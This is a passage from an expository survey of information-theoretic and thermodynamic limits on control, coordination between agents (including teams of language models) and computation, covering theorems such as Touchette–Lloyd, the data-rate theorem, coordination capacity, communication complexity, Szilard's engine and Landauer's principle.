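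The gap between the third and fourth columns also affects what an observer can infer. When the player sees four bits, the entropy falls by 2.17 bits, so an observer could conclude only that the player has at least 1.17 bits. A different starting distribution gives a better test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, this player always guesses correctly, and the entropy falls from four bits to zero. The observer can conclude that the player has at least three bits. In a harsher version of the game, a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. B is then zero, and the observer can conclude from the same test that the player has all four bits.

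### Why the blind term covers every starting distribution

The inequality would be false if it compared the agent with a blind policy that faces the same starting distribution, though that comparison might seem fairer. The harsher game shows this. Suppose the computer picks either 01111 or 10111, with equal probability, and the player sees which. The player has one bit of information and always enters the right string, so the entropy falls from one bit to zero. A blind player enters one of the two strings and is wrong half the time, in which case the output is random. The final entropy is then 3.48 bits, so one bit of information has improved the result by 3.48 bits.

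The proof explains why. A player who has seen the string faces a new distribution in which the string is certain. A blind policy starting from that distribution would also finish with zero entropy, so it would avoid the large increase. B has to cover every distribution an agent might face after looking, so the theorem makes it cover all distributions.

But B can be so large that the bound rules out nothing. If the game had a button that erased the string, B would be five bits, the most entropy the string can have. Even if a player never touched the button and matched every string by looking, the matches would then give an observer no evidence that the player had looked.

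The problem is worse if average reward replaces entropy. A blind policy then does best when the environment always starts in the state where its action earns the most. For a door with a password, that is the state in which the password is whatever the agent types. No sighted policy can earn more, so the inequality would hold even without its information term. Majumdar and colleagues' theorem about tasks with a score avoids this problem because its blind reward, R₀, is calculated for the actual starting distribution.

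### Getting close to a goal

People usually want a particular outcome but sometimes want a varied one. A poker player holding a pair of nines against a large raise should vary between raising, calling and folding, because an opponent can exploit a fixed habit. A 2026 extension of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem therefore replaces low entropy with closeness to a goal distribution.

Let q be the distribution of outcomes that the agent is aiming for, and let p(y|x) be the distribution it actually produces when the state is x. The agent's miss is the average over states of D(q‖p(y|x)), the KL divergence between the two. Let M be the smallest miss that any blind policy can achieve from the actual starting distribution. If an agent meets the goal exactly in every state, then

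I(X;A) ≥ M

The proof uses a blind policy that takes each action as often as the agent does overall. Averaged over states, the divergence between the agent's action distribution and this policy's is exactly I(X;A). By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the two policies' outcomes can't be larger than that. The agent's outcomes follow q, so the blind policy's miss is at most I(X;A), and by definition it is at least M. If the agent comes close to the goal without meeting it exactly, the inequality needs a correction term.

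Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. Its goal is always to be out, with the umbrella if it rains and without it otherwise. The best blind policy takes the umbrella half the time and misses the goal by one bit. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have at least one bit of information about the weather. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 0.92 bits. The original theorem gives no minimum, because a blind agent can make the outcome certain by staying at home.

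The difference is also large for a service with six possible faults and five repairs. Suppose the faults are equally likely, four of the repairs fix one fault each, and the fifth fixes the other two. The best blind policy tries the fifth repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, which gives an M of 2.25 bits. An engineer who always chooses the right repair needs at least that much information about the fault. The original theorem gives a minimum of only 0.26 bits, because its blind term is 2.32 bits. A blind policy achieves that value by always applying the same repair when the fault is one of five that the repair cannot fix. The repair always fails, so the outcome has no entropy.

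M is harder to calculate when several repairs can fix the same fault. An iterative method starts by giving every repair the same probability, then repeatedly increases the probability of the repairs that bring the outcome closer to the goal. The method requires only the frequency of each fault and the effect of each repair, so an observer can find M without knowing anything about the engineer.

### What an optimal policy reveals about the world

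An agent also needs information about the rules that connect its actions to their results. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much of this information an optimal policy contains. Their world has n states, with m possible actions in each. Every action in every state has its own set of probabilities for what happens next. An observer who knows nothing about these probabilities treats all possible sets of them as equally likely. The agent earns rewards for being in some states rather than others, and its policy is a fixed list that gives one action for each state. Harwood and colleagues proved that learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly

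n log₂ m bits

about the rules.

With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ possible policies. If one policy is optimal in some world, we can make another optimal by swapping the effects of their two actions in every state where they differ. This pairs each world where the first policy is optimal with a world where the second is, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of possible worlds. Ties make up a negligible share. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in mⁿ. With three states and two actions there are eight policies, so learning the optimal one provides three bits of information about the world. On a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves from each, it provides 128 bits.

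The result holds for almost any way of adding up rewards over time, as long as at least two states have different rewards. It applies only to an exactly optimal agent that sees the full state, has no memory and always acts the same way in the same state. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal agents, and agents that have memory or see only part of the state, to later work.

If an agent finds the optimal policy no matter what the grid's rules are, its observations and anything its designers built into it must together contain at least 128 bits of information about those rules. This follows from the data processing inequality.

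This figure assumes, however, that an agent learns nothing about one square from another. The minimum is much lower in a world with regular rules. For example, if each of four buttons always moves the agent in the same direction (up, down, left or right), but the agent doesn't know which button does what, there are only 24 possible arrangements, so 4.6 bits are enough to settle what to do on all 64 squares.

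An observer can learn only part of the rules from the policy, because specifying exact probabilities would take infinitely many bits. An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals more. Harwood and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover approximate values for all the probabilities from its choices. None of these results shows how an agent stores what it knows. A thermostat's actions also carry information about a room's temperature, but few people would say it contains a model of the world.

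### Keeping an unstable system steady

Information about a system goes out of date, most quickly when the system is unstable. A pencil balanced on its point falls faster the further it leans, so someone trying to keep it upright has to keep looking. In the early 2000s, Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, worked out how much feedback such a task needs. They studied linear systems, in which each independent component of the error grows or shrinks by a fixed factor λ at each step. According to their *data-rate theorem*, a controller can keep the errors bounded if

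feedback rate > Σ log₂|λ|

where the rate is in bits per step and the sum covers only the factors larger than one. No controller can do so at a lower rate. A system with growth factors of 2 and 4 needs more than three bits per step, and any components that shrink by themselves add nothing.

Suppose a system has one error, which doubles at every step. The controller knows that the error lies somewhere in a range of width L. It receives a message of b bits, which identifies one of 2ᵇ equal parts of that range, and then pushes the system so that this part is centred on zero. The push shifts the range of possible errors but does not make it narrower. The range then doubles in width, and outside disturbances add up to w. The new width is

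L′ = 2L/2ᵇ + w

With one bit per step, the range grows by w each time, without limit. With two bits it settles at 2w, with three at 1.33w and with ten at 1.002w. The latest disturbance always arrives after the latest measurement, so no amount of information can bring the range below w, and going beyond ten bits gains the controller almost nothing.

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives the same threshold. A push chosen without information about the state cannot stop the range from doubling, so under blind control the entropy rises by at least one bit per step. The controller's actions must therefore carry at least one bit about the state per step to keep the entropy from rising.

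For everyday objects the required rate is small. If a weight sits at the top of a light rod one metre long, balanced on a moving base, a small lean grows by a factor of 2.7 about every 0.3 seconds, and the controller needs about 4.5 bits per second to correct it. For a ten-centimetre rod, it needs about 14. An ordinary camera supplies millions of bits per second, so the data rate doesn't limit a robot balancing either rod. The robot is more likely to fail because its motors are slow or weak. The theorem assumes that the controller can push as hard as necessary, but a real motor can't recover the rod beyond a certain lean, even with perfect information.

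The timing of the bits also matters. Suppose a link delivers a perfect measurement half the time and nothing the other half. Its average rate has no limit, since a perfect measurement can contain any number of bits. But each missed measurement doubles the error, which quadruples its square, and the chance of missing the next one is a half, so the average squared error grows without limit. It stays finite in this system only if the link fails less than a quarter of the time.

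### Steering chaos with small pushes

In a chaotic system, small errors grow as they do in the pencil, but the system stays within fixed limits and keeps wandering. Long forecasts fail even when we know the rules exactly. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a way to control such systems with small pushes. A chaotic system has many regular motions that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it, just as a pencil could in principle stand on its point. Their method waits until the system comes close to one of these motions, then corrects it slightly at each step to keep it there.

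Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem to this method, using a standard example of chaos called the logistic map. Each value of x determines the next by the rule

next x = r x (1 − x)

With r set to 3.9, x varies irregularly between about 0.1 and 0.98. It would stay at about 0.7436 if it started at exactly the right value, but any small error is multiplied by about 1.9 and changes sign at each step. Starting 0.01 too high, x is 0.019 too low after one step and more than 0.1 away after four. If the controller instead raises r from 3.9 to 4.0 for the first step, the error shrinks from 0.01 to less than 0.001. The controller then measures x again and makes another small change to r.

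Near this point, the controller needs about 0.93 bits per step, the base-two logarithm of 1.9. For the general case, Touchette and Lloyd assume that every setting available to the controller is chaotic. Blind control then only adds entropy, because each setting stretches any range of uncertainty. The controller's measurements must supply at least as many bits per step as the least chaotic setting adds. The actual method needs somewhat more because its settings stretch the range by different amounts.

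A forecaster of the same system would need far more precise information. The *prediction horizon* is the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. If errors double at every step, a forecaster who measures the state to one part in a thousand reaches that horizon after about ten steps. To forecast 100 steps ahead as well as one step ahead, they would need about 99 more bits in the first measurement, which means measuring nearly 10³⁰ times more finely. Controlling the system for 100 steps also takes about 100 bits, but the controller can collect them one or two at a time with an ordinary instrument. Anyone who argues that chaos limits a superintelligent AI therefore has to consider whether the AI could keep measuring and correcting the system instead of forecasting it.

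The method can hold a system only to motions that the system already has, and the controller may have to wait a long time for the system to come near the right one. The controller must also be able to push on the system, measure it before the errors grow too large, and overcome outside disturbances. Someone who can only observe a chaotic system gains nothing from the method and still faces the forecaster's problem.

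### Low entropy and blind force

Touchette and Lloyd noted that control takes more than limiting a system's entropy. A heating system stuck at 40°C has lower entropy than one that varies between 19°C and 21°C, but nobody would prefer it. A switch that is always up and one that is always down both have zero entropy, so the theorem does not distinguish between them, even if one position starts a fire. An agent could remove as much entropy as the theorem allows without achieving anything that it or anyone else wants. It could also greatly improve its situation while making it less predictable, for example by moving from certain poverty to a fortune of uncertain size.

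The information term also leaves out what an agent can do by force, without observing its environment. Suppose a street has 100 houses, each of which could be in any of 1,000 equally likely conditions. A bulldozer that levels the street removes about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the houses, even if its driver never looks inside them. Blind policies can also be useful. A vaccination programme that covers everyone protects the people who would have fallen ill, even though nobody knows who they are.

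How much an agent can achieve depends on its energy, materials and machines, which the theorem takes as given when it fixes B. A ceiling argument based on the theorem therefore needs an estimate of B for the actions the agent could eventually take. An agent that builds a more powerful machine increases B. Designing the first bulldozer takes a lot of information, but the agent can reuse the design on every street.

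## Proofs about coordination between agents

When several agents work together, one may need facts that only another can see. They can exchange messages, but messages take bits and time. Several theorems give the minimum number of bits that a group must exchange to act as a single agent. This minimum ranges from zero to about the number of bits in the agents' observations.

### Coordination capacity

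Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, studied what a group can do together when the links between its members carry a limited number of bits. They described a group's behaviour by its joint pattern, which is how often each combination of actions occurs. *Coordination capacity* is the set of joint patterns a group can achieve at given message rates.

If the agents choose all the actions themselves and share a source of randomness, they can achieve any pattern without messages. For example, each can start the same random number generator from the same time stamp. This changes when circumstances dictate one agent's action. Suppose chance sets Alice's action X, and Alice then sends Bob R bits per action to help him choose his own action, Y. Over a long series of actions, they can achieve a pattern if and only if

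R ≥ I(X;Y)

A lower rate is not enough because Bob learns about Alice's actions only through her messages, so the data processing inequality applies.

The required rate is often surprisingly low. Suppose there are 100 tasks, Alice gets one at random each day, and Bob must pick a different one. Telling Bob which task Alice has takes 6.64 bits a day, but the theorem requires only log₂(100/99), or 0.0145 bits. To get close to that rate, Alice and Bob prepare a long list of random schedules for Bob, each covering 1,000 days. A random schedule has about one chance in 23,000 of never clashing with Alice's tasks. Once Alice knows her tasks for the whole period, she finds a schedule that works and sends Bob its position on the list. This takes about 15 bits, compared with 6,644 for a full list of her tasks.

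Agents have to communicate more when there are fewer spare tasks. If there are three tasks and Bob must avoid Alice's, Alice has to send him 0.58 bits a day. If a third agent, Carol, takes the remaining task and hears only from Bob, Alice has to send Bob 1.58 bits a day and Bob has to send Carol 0.58.

### Copies of one program

Two copies of one program can share a plan and a source of randomness from the start. Suppose one copy takes orders in a restaurant and the other runs the kitchen. Each morning, both must pick the same daily special from eight dishes. If they run the same code with the same random seed, they always match. Each copy's choice carries three bits of information about the other's without any messages between them, because both received the seed in advance.

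Now suppose a customer orders one of the eight dishes, and only the copy at the tables hears the order. One of eight desserts is ready, and only the copy in the kitchen sees which. The kitchen copy must cook the right dish, and the table copy must offer the right dessert. Without messages, each is right one time in eight. If they guess independently, both are right one time in 64.

A shared plan improves on this. The copies number the dishes and desserts from one to eight, and each assumes that the other's number is the same as its own. Both are right whenever the numbers match, which happens one time in eight. No plan can do better, since neither copy alone can be right more often than that. Being identical lets the copies guess wrong at the same time, but it doesn't tell either of them what the other has seen. To succeed every time, each copy needs to send the other three bits.

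People without a shared program often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do the same. It used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham and measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where success depended more on culture. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models to the human level or above. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families.

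More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. The options were shuffled and each copy saw only its own list, so two copies using this rule could give different answers.

### Signalling through actions

Agents without a separate message link can still communicate through their actions. In *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, Gossner, Hernández and Neyman (2006) studied repeated games in which a better-informed player can communicate this way but gives up some payoff by doing so. In the best-known example, someone tosses a fair coin many times. Before each toss, Alice and Bob both guess the result, and they win the round only if both are right. Alice knows all the results in advance, while Bob sees each result and Alice's guess only after the round. They can agree on a plan before Alice learns the results.

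If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob learns nothing about later tosses and they win half the rounds. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes better plans. In one, Alice uses a guess to announce the more common result among the next three tosses, and Bob guesses that result all three times, so he is right at least twice. If one of the three tosses differs from the other two, Bob guesses it wrong and the round is lost anyway, so Alice uses her guess in that round to announce the majority of the following three tosses. If all three are the same, she makes the announcement in the last of the three rounds and risks losing that round. This plan wins 70.8% of rounds.

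The best possible plans come as close as one likes to 81.07%. To prove that none can exceed this, we start with the fact that each toss carries one bit. Alice's guesses follow from the tosses and the plan, so the tosses and her guesses together also carry one bit per round. Bob's guess depends only on earlier rounds. On average, therefore, at least one bit of uncertainty about the toss and Alice's guess must remain for someone who knows only Bob's guess in that round. Given Bob's guess, there are four possible combinations of toss and Alice's guess, and only one of them wins. If they win a fraction w of the rounds, the uncertainty is at most h(w) for whether they win, plus log₂ 3 for which of the three losing combinations occurs if they don't. So

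h(w) + (1 − w) log₂ 3 ≥ 1

which fails once w exceeds 0.8107.

At this maximum, Alice and Bob lose in three ways, each in 6.3% of rounds. In the first, Bob is right but Alice deliberately guesses wrong to send him information. In the other two, Bob is wrong because Alice hasn't sent him enough information. Alice is also wrong in one of these, but this makes no difference because the round is already lost. Bob's guesses carry 0.45 bits per round about the tosses, exactly as much as Alice's guesses can supply. Wittur (2018) explains in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions* that the less-informed player cannot use more information than the other sends. If Alice could talk to Bob freely, they would win every round.

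### Delay

In this game Alice has to know the tosses early enough to signal them. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) works out what happens with different delays. If Alice learns each toss only in time for her own guess, and Bob sees that guess one round later, his guesses are independent of the tosses he is trying to predict, so they win at most half the rounds. Sending more bits per round wouldn't help, because Alice could only tell Bob about tosses that are already over. If Bob saw each of Alice's guesses before making his own, he could copy it, and they would win every round.

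Most facts stay true for a while, so a late report still has some value. Suppose a road is either open or closed, and each minute it has a 10% chance of switching. A perfect report of the road's state carries one bit of information about its current state when fresh, 0.53 bits after a minute, 0.08 after five minutes and less than 0.01 after ten. Adding detail about the road's past state doesn't restore the lost information. A group that must respond within a minute therefore has to rely on what each member sees and on plans made in advance.

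### Communication complexity

Agents often need only the answer to one question about their combined data. In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao began the study of *communication complexity*, the least number of bits that two parties must exchange to answer such a question. The theory assumes that both parties have unlimited computing power, so greater intelligence cannot lower the minimum.

Suppose two offices each hold a one-gigabyte file, or eight billion bits, and want to know whether the files are identical. To be certain, they may have to exchange about eight billion bits. If they share random numbers and accept a tiny chance of error, 20 bits are enough. For each bit, both offices use the random numbers to select the same positions in their files, about half of the total, and one tells the other whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. If the files differ,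 each check detects the difference half the time, wherever it is, so twenty independent checks all miss it about one time in a million. *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) notes that without shared random numbers, the number of bits needed is still only proportional to the logarithm of the file's length. For these files, that is about a hundred bits.

Deciding whether two sets overlap is much harder. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a calendar with 1,000 slots and want to know whether they are both free in any of them. They may share only one free slot, and a random spot check will usually miss it. *Deterministic Distributed Algorithms and Lower Bounds in the Hybrid Model* (2021) gives the standard result that, in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is proportional to the number of slots, even if they share random numbers, talk back and forth and accept some errors.

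The proof is simpler when only Alice can send a message. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), consider the case where Bob is free in just one slot. Alice doesn't know which, so her message must let him find out whether she is free in any given slot. If he may be wrong 10% of the time, Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty about each slot to 0.47 bits. Her message must then contain at least 531 bits when her free slots are random. If Bob can speak first, he names his slot in ten bits and Alice answers in one. This uses fewer bits but adds a round trip, which matters when facts go out of date.

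These are worst-case results. If Alice and Bob are each free half the time at random, Alice can propose her free slots one by one, and on average Bob will accept the second. Even the worst case is often manageable. A calendar with a million slots takes up 125 kilobytes, which an ordinary internet connection sends in well under a second. The minimum limits agents in practice when the data are vast, the link is slow, or the agents have to hide or ration their messages.

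### Teams of language models

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested language models on a version of the calendar problem. One agent held a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry the team needed. They could exchange 64 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The team answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked first, and 74 when the first agent had to send entries without knowing the question.

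That loss came from a wasteful message format. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, so 64 tokens can hold far more than 64 yes-or-no entries. When Chu and Shen compressed the manual, the team answered all 50 sampled questions without asking first. With 1,024 entries, the compressed manual fitted into 256 tokens, but the model reading it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when Chu and Shen allowed it more reasoning, so its earlier errors came from limited computation.

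How much agents learn from each other also depends on what they share. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If all combinations are equally likely, each agent gives a 50% chance that they match. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but they can work out the answer if they tell each other which connector was ordered and which arrived. In tests that also covered capacity and temperature ratings, teams that pooled probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, and teams that shared the facts got all 60.

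*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses the data processing inequality to prove that when all the agents have the same evidence, their messages cannot add information about the answer. Discussion may still help a model reason, but so may letting one model think for longer or try several times. In one set of 14 comparisons that *PACE* reanalysed, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for five agents that debated and 74.7% for a simple vote among five separate attempts. Across nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below alternatives that used repeated attempts or a matched budget.

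In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the same inequality to teams of agents that pass summaries to one another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. They gave single agents and teams the same reasoning budget on questions that require several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and a debating team 38.0%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the debating team 37.0%. The proof assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models often overlook facts in long texts, and a team that divides up the reading may then do better.

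Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the similarity that helps them match their actions makes them less useful as a check on each other. Suppose a hundred agents each make an estimate, with errors of the same typical size, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their average is only as accurate as that of 3.3 independent agents, and adding more agents barely helps. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence.

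Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends most on the type of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explained 37% of the variation in results.

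Kim and colleagues use the term "coordination tax" for the loss from compressing what each agent knows into messages. Their experiments measure this loss by dividing a fixed budget among more agents. An owner who can pay for a hundred full-sized agents doesn't have to split a budget this way. Those agents can do about a hundred times as much work as one if they have a hundred separate jobs, with hardly any messages between them. But most of them would have nothing to do on a single job where every step depends on the last.

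## Physical limits on information, and laboratory tests

In the theorems so far, a bit is abstract, but a real bit has to be stored in something physical, such as an electric charge or the position of a molecule. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, therefore limits what an agent can do with it. Knowing something about a system lets an agent extract extra work from it, and erasing the record of that knowledge releases heat. At room temperature, both amounts are about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Extracting one joule of work, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, takes about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

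### Szilard's engine

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that watches the molecules of a gas and works a trapdoor between two chambers. It would let fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, heating one chamber and cooling the other. The temperature difference could drive an engine. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which no repeating process can draw heat from a source at a single temperature and turn all of it into work.

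Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in 1929. Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, describe the cycle of his engine:

1. One molecule moves around in a box whose walls are at temperature T.
2. An operator slides a partition into the middle. The molecule is equally likely to be on either side.
3. The operator looks to see which side it is on, which provides one bit.
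4. The operator hangs a weight so that the partition will lift it by moving towards the empty side. The molecule pushes the partition slowly to the end of the box, and heat from the walls replaces the energy it gives up.
5. The operator removes the partition, and the box is as it was at the start.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As the volume doubles, the work done is

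∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Without looking, the operator would hang the weight on the wrong side half the time.

### What a measurement is worth

Sagawa and Ueda proved a limit for any measurement on any system at a single temperature. It is simplest in *nats*, the unit of information that comes from using natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2, or 0.69, nats. If a measurement provides I nats of mutual information, the average work W that an agent can extract satisfies

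W ≤ −ΔF + kT I

Here ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, the energy it could deliver as work at that temperature. Szilard's box returns to its initial state, so ΔF is zero and the information accounts for all the work.

The limit also holds for unreliable measurements. Suppose the operator misjudges the molecule's side a quarter of the time. If the operator pushed the partition all the way, a wrong reading would mean compressing the molecule into zero volume, which would take unlimited work. The best plan is to stop when the side indicated by the reading fills three-quarters of the box. A correct reading then lets the molecule's space grow by a factor of 1.5, which yields kT ln 1.5 of work, and a wrong one halves the space, which takes kT ln 2. The average gain is 0.13 kT, which equals the limit for the 0.19 bits that the reading supplies. The calculation is the same as for Kelly's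 gambler with equally reliable tips.

### The cost of erasing

After one cycle the operator still has a record of where the molecule was. An operator with a finite memory must eventually erase old records to make room for new ones. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Resetting a memory that could hold 0 or 1 reduces its two possible states to one. The laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the difference between them must pass into the random motion of nearby molecules as heat.

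Szilard himself thought that measurement was the step that required work. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's, later showed that measurement can in principle be done without work, so the second law must hold because of the work needed for erasure. Sagawa and Ueda found that this applies only to memories whose two states are physically alike. If the states differ, the work for either step can be made as small as one likes, but measurement and erasure together always require at least kT I. The operator therefore puts in at least as much work as the engine yields.

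Operations that erase nothing, such as flipping a bit, have no minimum energy requirement. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* reviews an experiment in which charge moved through a resistor without destroying any information, and the heat released was far below kT ln 2. Designers of reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits as they calculate, hope to exploit this.

### Tests with beads and electrons

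Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) built the first engine of this type, described in *Information heat engine*. They pinned a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass plate in water, where collisions with water molecules turned the pair at random. An electric field acted like a spiral staircase, so the beads tended to move down. A camera and a computer checked their position every 44 milliseconds. If the beads had moved up into a chosen region, the computer inverted the field, changing their position from one of high energy to one of low energy, and they usually continued upwards.

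The beads were in that region in 5.9% of checks, so each check supplied 0.22 nats of information. On average, the beads gained 0.062 kT more energy per cycle than the field gave them, or 28% of the limit. They fell short of the limit because the field changed abruptly and the computer didn't use readings outside the region. The beads settle into a valley in about 10 milliseconds, and when the computer took longer than that to respond, they moved to lower valleys.

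A gain of 28% cannot show exactly where the limit lies, so Toyabe and colleagues also tested a stricter prediction, an equation that covers the whole spread of gains and losses rather than their average. They measured the two sides of the equation in separate experiments, and the results agreed over a wide range of delays.

Koski, Maisi and colleagues came closer to the limit in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014). Their engine had two tiny metal islands at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, with one extra electron that could hop between them. A detector found which island held the electron, and a quick change of voltage trapped it there. As the voltage slowly returned to its starting value, heat made the electron hop again, and the circuit collected the energy as work. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine yielded an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 of work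 per cycle, or 0.9 kT ln 2 in cycles where the feedback worked. Without the measurement, each cycle would have required 1.55 kT ln 2 of work on average.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account of a test of Landauer's principle by a group in Lyon in 2012. A laser held a glass bead two micrometres wide in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the traps, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards 0, and raised the barrier again. Slower erasure released less heat, with the average falling from about 1.5 kT for a ten-second push towards an estimated limit of 0.72 kT, compared with Landauer's limit of 0.69 kT. Some individual runs released less heat than Landauer's limit, which applies only to the average.

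Each of those measurements was uncertain by 0.15 kT, and the averages left out runs in which the bead ended in the wrong trap. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, pointed out that the Lyon test had only partly erased the information. They confirmed the principle more precisely with an electrically steered bead.

These experiments support the same exchange rate between information and energy at temperatures that differ by a factor of about 3,000, but each used one particle and about one bit at a time. Toyabe's beads gained energy at about 6 × 10⁻²¹ watts, so collecting one joule would take them five trillion years. The camera and computer used far more energy than the beads gained.

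Researchers have since built such engines from DNA, and *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026) extends the work to a quantum system. In *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025), Goerlich, Hoek and colleagues review the field and explain that most engines fall short of the limit because some of their steps cannot run in reverse, and that noisy or late measurements can stop an engine from producing any work. One group overcame the noise by combining each measurement with earlier ones to estimate where the particle was. This better reasoning extracted more work with the same instrument by using information that the engine would otherwise have wasted.

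### The price of useless memory

Knowledge of a changing system loses its value as it goes out of date. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, worked out what this costs. They considered a system, such as a molecule in a living cell, that a changing signal pushes around. The system's state carries some information about the signal's present value, I_mem, and some about its next value, I_pred. On average, each change in the signal wastes

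kT (I_mem − I_pred)

of energy that could have done work. Information about the present is worth kT per nat while it is current, and once the signal has moved on, only the predictive part keeps its value. Still and colleagues call the rest "useless nostalgia".

In the earlier example of a road that sometimes switches between open and closed, a one-bit report loses 0.47 bits of its information in the first minute. A memory that tracks the road wastes 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules a minute at room temperature. It would waste no energy if the road never changed, and the energy equivalent of one full bit per minute if the road's state were random each minute.

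Useless memory sets a minimum on the total energy wasted, because the system can waste more as it settles after each change. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found in simple models that useless memory accounts for all the wasted energy when the signal changes very slowly, and for only part of it otherwise. The theorem also assumes that the system does not influence the signal, which is rarely true of an agent acting on its surroundings.

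One molecule of ATP, the fuel of living cells, releases about 20 kT of energy, equivalent to about 29 bits at kT ln 2 per bit. A molecular machine that stored a few useless bits at every step would therefore waste a noticeable share of its fuel. A computer uses so much more energy per operation that the same waste would be undetectable.

### Outer limits on storage and speed

Other laws of physics limit how much information an object can hold and how fast it can compute. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that an object of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

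2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, with all its mass counted as energy, this gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The bound covers complete systems whose own gravity is weak. Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, answers several proposed counterexamples.

The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least

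t = h / 4E

to change into a state that a measurement can always tell apart from the first, where h is Planck's constant. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short version of the proof. Let pₙ be the probability that the system has energy Eₙ. For the two states to be fully distinguishable, the averages of cos(Eₙt/ħ) and sin(Eₙt/ħ), weighted by pₙ, must both be zero. For any x ≥ 0,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

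Setting x to Eₙt/ħ and averaging both sides gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t cannot be less than h/4E.

Lloyd applied this result to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass were converted to energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors would make each one slower and leave the total unchanged. Lloyd calculated that the computer could store about 10³¹ bits, based on the number of states that matter and radiation with this energy could occupy. This is far below Bekenstein's maximum. The computer's contents would be at hundreds of millions of degrees, and the operator would need complete control over them. Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach these limits, although some small quantum devices already run as fast as the energy in their logic gates permits.

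### How far AI hardware is from the limits

Takahashi and Hayashi assume that AI hardware performs about 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule. A kilowatt of such hardware would perform 2.5 × 10¹⁴ per second, and Lloyd's computer would perform about 2 × 10³⁶ times as many. Each arithmetic operation involves many elementary ones, but counting those would reduce the gap only slightly. According to Lloyd, ordinary computers are so much slower because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms and because they use billions of electrons to register a single bit.

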